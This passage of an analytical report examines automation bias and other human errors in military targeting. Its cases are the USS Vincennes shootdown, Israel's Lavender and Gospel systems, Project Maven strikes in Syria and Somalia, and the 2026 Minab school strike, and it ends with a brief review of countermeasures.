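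Most of those reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who repeated them whenever there was a gap on the internal circuit. The ship's main air-defense adviser passed them on to Rogers as fact. The correct altitude was available on the adviser's console, but he told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers relied on the adviser and was watching the large screens, which could not show altitude.

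### Scenario fulfillment

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", unconsciously distorting information to fit an expected course of events. He was convinced that an F-14 was attacking. An attacking fighter might well descend, so under stress he could have perceived a descent in numbers that showed a climb.

This resembles confirmation bias but is more extreme than what the USS Iowa experiment found. If the medical explanation is right, the coordinator mistook a sign that the aircraft was harmless for a sign of attack, rather than just discounting it.

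Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator had confused altitude with range or that listeners had mistaken his range reports for altitudes. Both numbers were in the low teens at the time. As the aircraft approached from 15 miles to 10, anyone who took its range in miles for its altitude in thousands of feet would have thought it was descending 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist says the coordinator reported.

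The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives a third explanation. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had given the old number to a US Navy jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone correctly answered that it was descending at 450 knots, but that was the jet, not the airliner. Fogarty ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft share one number on the data link between ships, but his timeline shows that an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the launch. By then, the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 385.

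Scenario fulfillment is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation. A confused number could have started the mistake without any bias, but expectation would still help explain why several people believed the reports and why the air-defense adviser did not look at his own console. The case can't show recency bias, because the last report agreed with what Rogers had already been told.

### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

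The U.S. Department of Defense report supports the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as climbing, but not the common claim that it identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. Kahn and colleagues, for example, write that the system identified a climbing civilian aircraft.

Aegis correctly showed the aircraft's position, course, speed and rising altitude, along with its Mode III code. It did not classify the aircraft as an airliner, and its radar operators could not tell how large it was. People assigned the labels "unknown-assumed enemy" and "F-14". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft".

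The Mode III code also did not settle whether the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode and flew along civilian air routes. The airliner was inside its assigned route but more than three miles from the center line, and Rogers believed that airliners normally stayed on the line. The data did show a steady climb, which was strong evidence against a diving attack but not proof that the aircraft was civilian.

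The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it had changed the outcome, because the aircraft was still approaching, was not answering and could have attacked from its real altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had himself repeated the crew's mistake when he first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor.

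### Would less trust in the machine have helped?

Greater distrust of Patriot might have saved the Tornado, if the battery crew had waited and the system had reclassified the aircraft. It might also have led someone to abort the missile that hit the F/A-18. On the Vincennes, greater distrust of Aegis could have made things worse, because the adviser needed to believe his console over his colleagues.

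Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, whose procedures favored Patriot's automatic decisions, with the Navy, which trained Aegis crews to make the decisions themselves. Both approaches failed, but the comparison can't show which is safer because the two systems faced different threats and the accidents were rare.

Trust in Aegis did play a smaller part in the loss of Flight 655. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing and judged it no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not pass this on because he assumed the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. The regional commander also approved the engagement partly because he trusted Aegis. But both men were relying on the Vincennes crew's interpretation of the data, which was much less reliable than the radar.

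A rule to check threatening reports against separate evidence would have applied to both kinds of error, but only if that evidence was available. On the Vincennes, the adviser could have checked the altitude at a glance. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a working transponder on the aircraft or a good connection to headquarters, and it could not have obtained either in a minute, however skeptical it was.

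## What is known about over-trust in Gaza and in early Maven strikes?

The public evidence does not show that automation bias caused any particular death in Gaza or in the early strikes that used Maven. Israeli officers have described approving targets with almost no checking, but they also said the army had authorized them to work that way. In Somalia, recorded civilian deaths from US strikes roughly tripled after the US military introduced Maven, but the rules on strikes loosened at about the same time and the number of strikes more than doubled.

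The public evidence on Gaza and the early Maven strikes consists of some official statements, a few named witnesses, much anonymous testimony, and outsiders' inferences from these. Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown, by contrast, had the ship's own tapes. Official statements can be self-serving, but an institution is accountable for them. Sources may have an innocent reason to stay anonymous, because describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, according to The Washington Post. Even so, readers cannot judge what an anonymous source was in a position to see.

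### What Lavender and Gospel produced

In April 2024, Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, reported the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for other people who shared them. Four of the officers said it marked as many as 37,000 people. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home.

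Gospel recommends buildings, rather than people, as targets. The Israeli military announced in November 2023 that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that Gospel generated 100 a day.

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, only to make sure the target was a man. He said he "had zero added value as a human" apart from giving a stamp of approval.

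Listening for a man's voice could catch only cases where Lavender had mistakenly marked a woman. If Lavender marked 100 people and was wrong about 10, even if half of those 10 were women, the check would remove only five names and leave five errors among the other 95. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which the check would not detect.

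The 90 percent figure may not apply to every list the system produced. A random sample of several hundred can measure an error rate to within a few percentage points, but only for the list it came from. B. said that when officers ran short of targets, they lowered the rating needed to make someone a target, and the system then marked police officers and civil defense workers as targets. If 90 percent of the 20,000 highest-rated people were militants but only 60 percent of the next 17,000 were, about 24 percent of the full list would be wrong, even if a sample from the top 20,000 had correctly put the error rate at 10 percent.

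The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, so it would have been ending just as the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another said the full list went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. If E. is right, Lavender played a smaller part in the early bombing than the report as a whole suggests.

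### The military's reply and later reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

The military's denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of an intelligence unit's AI center described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture. The system was used in 2021 and the officer did not call it Lavender, but the lecture is better evidence that the military scored people in this way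 than anonymous testimony alone.

The statement about directives may well be true, but it concerns what analysts were supposed to do. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. Elliott suggests that the military described the process as designed, while the officers described what happened under pressure in the first weeks. A former US military lawyer objected in the comments that Elliott had relied too readily on unnamed sources. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully assess such reports without access to the military's systems.

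The Washington Post published an investigation in December 2024 based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Two of them said the military used to require two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction but reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Reviews of recommendations from Lavender and Gospel took between three minutes and five hours, so B.'s figure of 20 seconds should not be applied to every review in Gaza.

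The newspaper also found that senior commanders were not told whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A former senior official doubted that even the people writing the reports always knew. Commanders can't decide how far to trust the software when they don't know which findings came from it. The military told the newspaper that its tools had made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

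The two investigations agree on Lavender's scores and on the weakening of checks. Readers can't tell whether the investigations had different sources, so it is unclear how much their agreement strengthens the evidence.

| Claim | Who made it | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel helped select thousands of targets | The military itself | Confirmed |
| Software scored people as likely militants | Anonymous sources in both investigations, and an officer's lecture | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
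| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four anonymous officers | Denies that a kill list existed |
| A sample was 90 percent accurate | Anonymous officers | Did not address this in its reply to the Guardian |
| A review took about 20 seconds | One anonymous officer, speaking of his own work | Says analysts must examine each target independently |
| Required human corroboration fell from two items to one | Two anonymous people | Says an officer must approve every recommendation |

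### Did reviewers defer to the machine, or did commanders choose the risk?

Some of the testimony sounds like automation bias. B. said that officers checked Lavender's results at first, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system" because it was usually right. Attention declined in much the same way in the laboratory studies of reliable aids. B. also said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have had a point, since the realistic alternative to Lavender was an analyst working under stress and with limited time.

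But the officers knew that the system made mistakes. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one told Abraham. Another defended the policy, arguing that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. If commanders knew that about one name in ten was wrong, accepted that rate and told officers not to look further, an officer who approved a wrong name was carrying out a policy. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch took this view in +972 Magazine, calling the ways the military used its systems "human decisions".

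The timing of another order supports this reading. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the military changed its rules at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 to let mid-ranking officers order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged to the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but said it had kept to the law, according to The Forward. Abraham's sources said officers received permission to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks after the rule change, so deference to those lists can't explain the earlier order.

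That order could also matter more than Lavender's errors. Suppose the military strikes 100 marked men in their homes, 10 of the men are civilians, and each strike kills the marked man and five civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians. With perfect identification, the military would not have made the 10 mistaken strikes, and 60 of those civilians would have lived. The other 450 would still have died because they were near men the software had identified correctly.

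A shortage of time does not fully explain the brief reviews either, because commanders could have allowed more than 20 seconds for each without much delay. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target center. If 100 of them had reviewed names for eight hours a day, they could have spent three minutes on each of 37,000 people and finished in a little over two days. Five hours for each person would have taken about 230 days, so commanders who wanted reviews that thorough would have had to pursue far fewer people.

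Over-trust and policy can both be part of the explanation, because the people who set a policy can trust a machine too much. If commanders still assumed 90 percent accuracy after officers had lowered the threshold, they were relying on a check that no longer applied. They would also have been unlikely to discover this, because Abraham's sources said the army had stopped checking whether strikes on junior militants had killed the right person, in order to save time.

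Better records could help to separate the explanations.

| Record | Would suggest over-trust by reviewers | Would suggest a command policy |
|---|---|---|
| Written orders | They required checks that officers skipped | They told officers to skip the checks |
| Computer logs | Officers had time to open the underlying intelligence but didn't | Names arrived faster than officers could examine them |
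| Rejected names | Officers saw contrary evidence and approved the name anyway | Officers rejected names and superiors overruled them |
| Names proposed by people | Officers checked these more carefully than Lavender's | Officers checked both equally briefly |

The military has not published any of these records. The available testimony supports policy better than over-trust as the explanation for most of the brief reviews, since the officers said their superiors had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. The clearest sign of something beyond policy comes from a person quoted in the Washington Post, who accepted that commanders had halved the checks because of the war but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work". If the rule still required one piece of human intelligence, those who attacked without any went beyond the policy. Over-trust in Lavender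 could explain this, but so could poor training or pressure for more targets.

### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a farm laborer named Barakat was riding home with two friends when US helicopters attacked their vehicle. The attack killed his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told NPR that he lost his right arm.

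The account of the harm comes from a named survivor. The US military rejected his claim, but outsiders can't examine all the evidence behind its position. After NPR investigated, the military opened a second review and never released the results.

Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, draws on the book and reports that Maven detected a vehicle the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. The identification of that vehicle as Barakat's seems to come from combining Manson's account of the detection with Barakat's account of the strike.

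If the account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Manson compared this kind of software to a program that labels the motorbikes and baskets in a film scene, "simply just identifying what is in front of you". Someone still had to judge whether the people inside the vehicle were hostile. If the software detects vehicles equally well whoever is in them, a detection is no evidence either way about whether the occupants are hostile (a likelihood ratio of 1).

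The same ability can protect soldiers. A Lawfare review of Manson's book describes another raid in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. But once an algorithm detects an object, a commander can misjudge it. When troops on a raid expect enemy reinforcements, a vehicle that suddenly appears on a screen may seem threatening simply because it is nearby. That error would be closer to the confirmation bias in the Kabul strike than to automation bias.

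To show automation bias at Barisha, an investigator would need evidence that the commander treated the detection as a sign of hostility, or skipped an available check because the software had found the vehicle. The public account does not include what the display showed or how long anyone watched the vehicle before the attack.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached US forces in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the counts, from which the last row of the table is calculated.

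| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 civilians killed per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

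The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least this large would still appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons.

Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since the military wanted it to find more targets faster. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike.

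Political decisions also seem to have strongly affected the number of strikes. According to Common Dreams, which cites a count by Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, the United States carried out 63 strikes in Somalia in 2019 and 51 during President Biden's four years in office. The military still used Maven elsewhere during those years, so the software's availability alone did not keep strikes at the 2019 level.

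It is also unclear how much anyone relied on Maven at first. Lawfare describes special operators who found the early software useless and disconnected it. Even after they began to find it helpful, more than half of its detections were wrong. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. The software arrived in December 2017, but troops could not have been over-trusting it while they had it disconnected.

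The casualty counts themselves are uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167. The minimum in Shabibi's comparison is 104 for four years alone, so the two totals presumably use different rules about which incidents to include. In early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed near El Buur on 1 April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). A Pentagon investigation of that strike, published by The Intercept (2023), found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures. The strike came about four months after Maven reached Somalia, but that timing does not show that anyone used the software.

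Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise and that the available cases are too few to establish AI's role. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair. The comparison doesn't rule out a benefit, though, because deaths under the looser rules might have risen further without the software. Palantir told Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, but these figures don't support that claim. Palantir joined the project only after Google left in 2018, so it may be describing a later and better system.

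A stronger test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules, but the military may not have the records for it. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on a night when the United States hit more than 85 targets. US Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi. When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether Maven had supported this strike.

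## What does the 2026 strike on the Minab school show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A US targeting database still listed the school as part of the naval base next door, although a fence had separated the two for about ten years. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry have told reporters that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. Automation bias is therefore a plausible reason nobody caught the mistake. But the mistake began with an old label that people had failed to correct, and commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date.

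### The school and the naval base

*US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, CNN) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) as one compound. By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, showed dozens of people apparently playing in the school's courtyard.

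Bloomberg published an account in September 2026, citing officials involved in the inquiry. According to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a satellite image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. But according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military had never linked that tool to its official target database, so the note did not reach the commanders.

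The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system. During operations in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, so outdated data was a problem before the Maven Smart System. The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the Minab building several times, but no one updated its entry.

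Old imagery may not fully explain the mistake. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence was already up and a commercial image had shown the playground markings. A careful look at even the old image might have raised doubts. Either nobody examined it again before the strike, or someone did and still saw a military site.

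### The strike and the death toll

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds during classes. U.S. Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated DIA information, according to two sources who spoke to Cohen and colleagues about the preliminary findings.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the final count by Minab's prosecutor. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks it down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

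The higher figures come from the Iranian government and state media. In March, Reuters (2026) quoted Tehran as saying that the strike had killed more than 175 children and teachers. Cohen and colleagues attribute a count of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 in total, to state media. But Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 as the state media's total for everyone killed, so one of these reports may be wrong about whom the figure covers. The lower counts are probably more reliable, because the prosecutor described who the victims were and the UN mission's count nearly matches the prosecutor's. The match is weaker confirmation if the mission relied partly on the prosecutor's list.

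### The unpublished inquiry

The military had strong evidence of its own responsibility within days. On 5 March, Reuters reported that an initial internal investigation pointed to US forces (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump nevertheless suggested at first that Iran had hit the school. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev.

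The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command but has not named the officer. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, CNN's Cohen reported in July (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Senators have demanded the findings several times. In June, some sought to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed them over, according to the Associated Press (*Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026).

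On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had not announced a release date by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, and it appears not to have released the report by early December.

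Cohen also found that the military had not completed its standard damage assessment, which normally has three stages after a notable strike. Analysts finished the first two within a week of the Minab strike, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which DIA analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. One source said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said instead that the Pentagon intended the independent inquiry to replace the third stage because the agencies involved in the strike should not be judging it.

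Whatever the reason, the delay had a practical drawback. Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the inquiry's witnesses had said, even though commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. Staff who don't find out which judgments were wrong have little chance to correct how much they rely on a database or a program.

The secrecy also means that most of what the public knows about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift the blame. An officer at Central Command has reason to blame the DIA's data or Maven, and a DIA analyst has reason to blame commanders who ignored warnings. Some accounts also share a source. The Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder relies on seems to be Bloomberg's own reporting, so the two accounts of the analyst's note probably count as one.

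### How the label got through the targeting process

The old label should have been subject to several checks before the strike, including warnings in the databases. According to Cohen, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes including the one on the school. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

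A warning that data is old helps a staff see where checking is most likely to be worthwhile, though it doesn't show that a particular building is a school. Even if 99 percent of the labels on a list of 1,000 sites were still right, ten would be wrong. Without warnings, a staff would have to check the whole list to find those ten. If the warnings covered 100 sites and included all ten errors, the staff could find them by checking only those 100.

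Vetting by intelligence agencies was another possible check, but it is optional, and it remains unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign, according to The Decoder. If the database warnings covered the school's entry, the commanders also had a specific reason to ask for vetting.

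Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, thinks nobody repeated the basic questions, such as "Is this still actually a military target?" (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*). Bryant was not part of the inquiry, but his view fits what Cohen's sources described.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, after an order in late February for an extensive assault. Bloomberg's sources said that staff had much less time to finalize targets than in earlier conflicts. But the school was a fixed site in a compound that the database had listed for years, so analysts could have checked it long before the order came. American leaders created most of the time pressure by choosing the start date and the length of the target list.

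The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm staff, whose job was to look for civilians. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, orders from Hegseth reduced that staff by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in the whole department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

Nobody can know whether a larger team would have noticed the school, but a rough calculation shows how much the cuts could slow the checking of sites. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to compare a site's label with a recent image, checking 1,000 sites takes 250 hours. Ten people could do that in about three working days, while one person would need about six weeks. The specialist would also have looked for signs of civilian life, whereas a target analyst mainly looks for reasons to strike.

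### Did the staff rely too much on Maven?

According to senior US officials cited in Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons. The software let staff assemble and vet a proposed target list in minutes instead of hours. EconoTimes reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Maven recommended the school's site, among others, for the first day, and some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much. Some had also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

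The table matches these reports to possible explanations and shows what each explanation still assumes.

| What sources report | What it fits | What is still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Omission error | That they would otherwise have checked the data themselves |
| Staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much | Commission error | That they could easily have found the contrary evidence |
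| Commanders bypassed warnings for expediency | A choice of speed over checking | That they understood the warnings to cover this site |
| The analyst's note never reached the target database | A failure of record-keeping | That someone would have acted on the note |
| The target list was new but its data was old | Recency bias | That the list made the data look current |

Some of the staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and this is the best evidence of automation bias. The case differs from the laboratory ones, though, because the aid in Skitka's flight simulator was meant to announce problems, while Maven may never have been meant to find stale intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

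Palantir later added a function of this kind, which suggests that Maven lacked it or performed it poorly in February. The addition doesn't settle who was at fault, because a company can improve a product after an accident it did not cause. The contract and the training material would help show whether the staff had good reason to expect a flag.

The lack of a warning from a system is reassuring only if the system would have flagged a problem. Suppose that 10 percent of the labels on a list are outdated. If the software flags 80 percent of the outdated labels and 5 percent of the sound ones, the chance that an unflagged label is outdated falls to about 2 percent. If the software can't detect outdated labels at all, the chance remains 10 percent. An officer who wrongly believes that the software is checking for outdated labels will therefore think the risk for each site on the list is less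 than a quarter of what it is.

A commission error is also possible, because some evidence contradicted the recommendation. Recent satellite images showed the courtyard in use, and even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, according to Reuters as cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But an officer may not have had time before the strike to look for evidence that a reporter could find afterward. If superiors allowed only a minute or two for each site, they were mainly responsible for the failure to search.

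The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are not fully consistent. If commanders bypassed warnings, a missing alert can't be the only explanation for the strike. Perhaps the commanders saw warnings in the databases that did not appear in Maven, where other officers were working. The strike would then have involved an omission error by the officers and a deliberate risk taken by the commanders. Testing this guess would require the computer logs.

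The public evidence also does not show whether the same staff would have done better without Maven. Anyone compiling the list by hand from the same database would have found the same wrong label, and earlier, presumably slower reviews of the building had not led anyone to correct it. But a slower staff would have produced a shorter list, which might not have included the school. Staff who spent hours on a list instead of minutes might also have looked at a recent image.

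### An old label on a new list

Recency bias would normally have protected the school, because all the later information showed that it was a school. Instead, the military kept relying on a label about ten years out of date, and even a good label becomes much less reliable in that time.

This doesn't mean that the commanders had the opposite bias, which is giving old evidence too much weight compared with new evidence. A person must have both to make that mistake, and the analyst's 2019 note never reached the commanders. The people who reviewed the building without updating its entry are more likely to have had this bias, but no public account describes what they saw or why they didn't update the entry.

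Confirmation bias could have affected those reviews. A reviewer who expects a naval facility might take a soccer pitch as recreation for sailors and the painted lines where pupils assemble as a parade ground. Military bases have both, so neither feature would count strongly against the label. Playground markings and a separate entrance are harder to explain on a naval base, especially together. But confirmation bias is only a possible explanation, and the reviewers may instead have had no easy way to correct the database.

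Recency bias could still have contributed through the date of the list. Maven's recommendations were new in February 2026, but the label behind this one was older. If the screen showed when the software produced the recommendation but not when anyone last observed the building, officers could easily have mistaken the old assessment for a current one. They could have made the same mistake with a newly typed list. None of the public reports describe the dates that officers saw.

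### Were people or AI to blame?

Several accounts blame people for the strike. Semafor's sources said humans were at fault, not AI, and Semafor adds that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab complex was a known, fixed site. The Washington Post (2026) interviewed more than a dozen people in the United States and Israel and reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause. Futurism reports that officials also told the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately "human error", whatever the inquiry found about software.

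The inquiry's reported findings contradict these accounts less than they seem to. Crust News, citing Bloomberg, lists flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI as causes, and Erfan adds staffing cuts. Erfan's title, that the Pentagon blames AI, therefore overstates the findings he summarizes. Over-reliance on AI is also a human error, so an official who blames people and an investigator who blames over-reliance could be describing the same officer's approval of a recommendation.

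The Semafor and Bloomberg reports differ on whether Maven helped select the school at all. Semafor is right that nobody needed AI to discover the site, since it was already in the database. But software can also rank known sites and assemble them into a list, which is closer to what Bloomberg's sources describe. On that account, people misidentified the school, and Maven passed on their error in a form that some officers trusted too much.

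Reports also conflict about the role of Claude, an Anthropic language model that the military used inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic said that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. That source may have wanted to protect the company. Neither report shows that Claude suggested the school, so the dispute matters more for understanding the campaign than for explaining this strike.

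The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not reporting the inquiry's findings. Even if he is right, automation bias could still have played a part, because it is an error by the person who decides.

Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, held the command responsible. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. A shortage of experienced targeteers could make over-reliance more likely, because less experienced staff would find it harder to notice that a target folder looks wrong.

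### The UN mission's conclusion

In a report published on 17 September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor a blast at the base had caused the damage, according to Associated Press. The missiles went where the military sent them, though this does not mean that anyone knowingly aimed at a school. The explanation therefore has to lie in how the military chose the target.

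The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also judged that the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence", as Crust News reports. Human Rights Watch had argued in March, in *Iran* (2026), that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The White House and the State Department dismissed the UN report, which is not legally binding.

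Some lawyers who are highly critical of the war also doubt the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) disputes the mission's legal analysis, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

The mission did not have access to the Pentagon's inquiry, and Shalev reports that Washington answered none of its three letters. It was therefore better able to judge the state of the database and the visible signs of a school than what particular officers knew. If CNN's sources are right that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings, the case for something worse than negligence is stronger. An officer who expected Maven to raise an alert would be much less culpable.

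## Which countermeasures work?

The most promising way to reduce automation bias is to have people record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation. In experiments this made them less likely to follow wrong advice, though it can also make them less likely to follow right advice. A short training game has reduced confirmation bias for at least two months, but the procedure intelligence agencies teach to counter it has done poorly in tests. There is no good evidence that any staff procedure reduces recency bias, and few of these measures have been tested with military staff.

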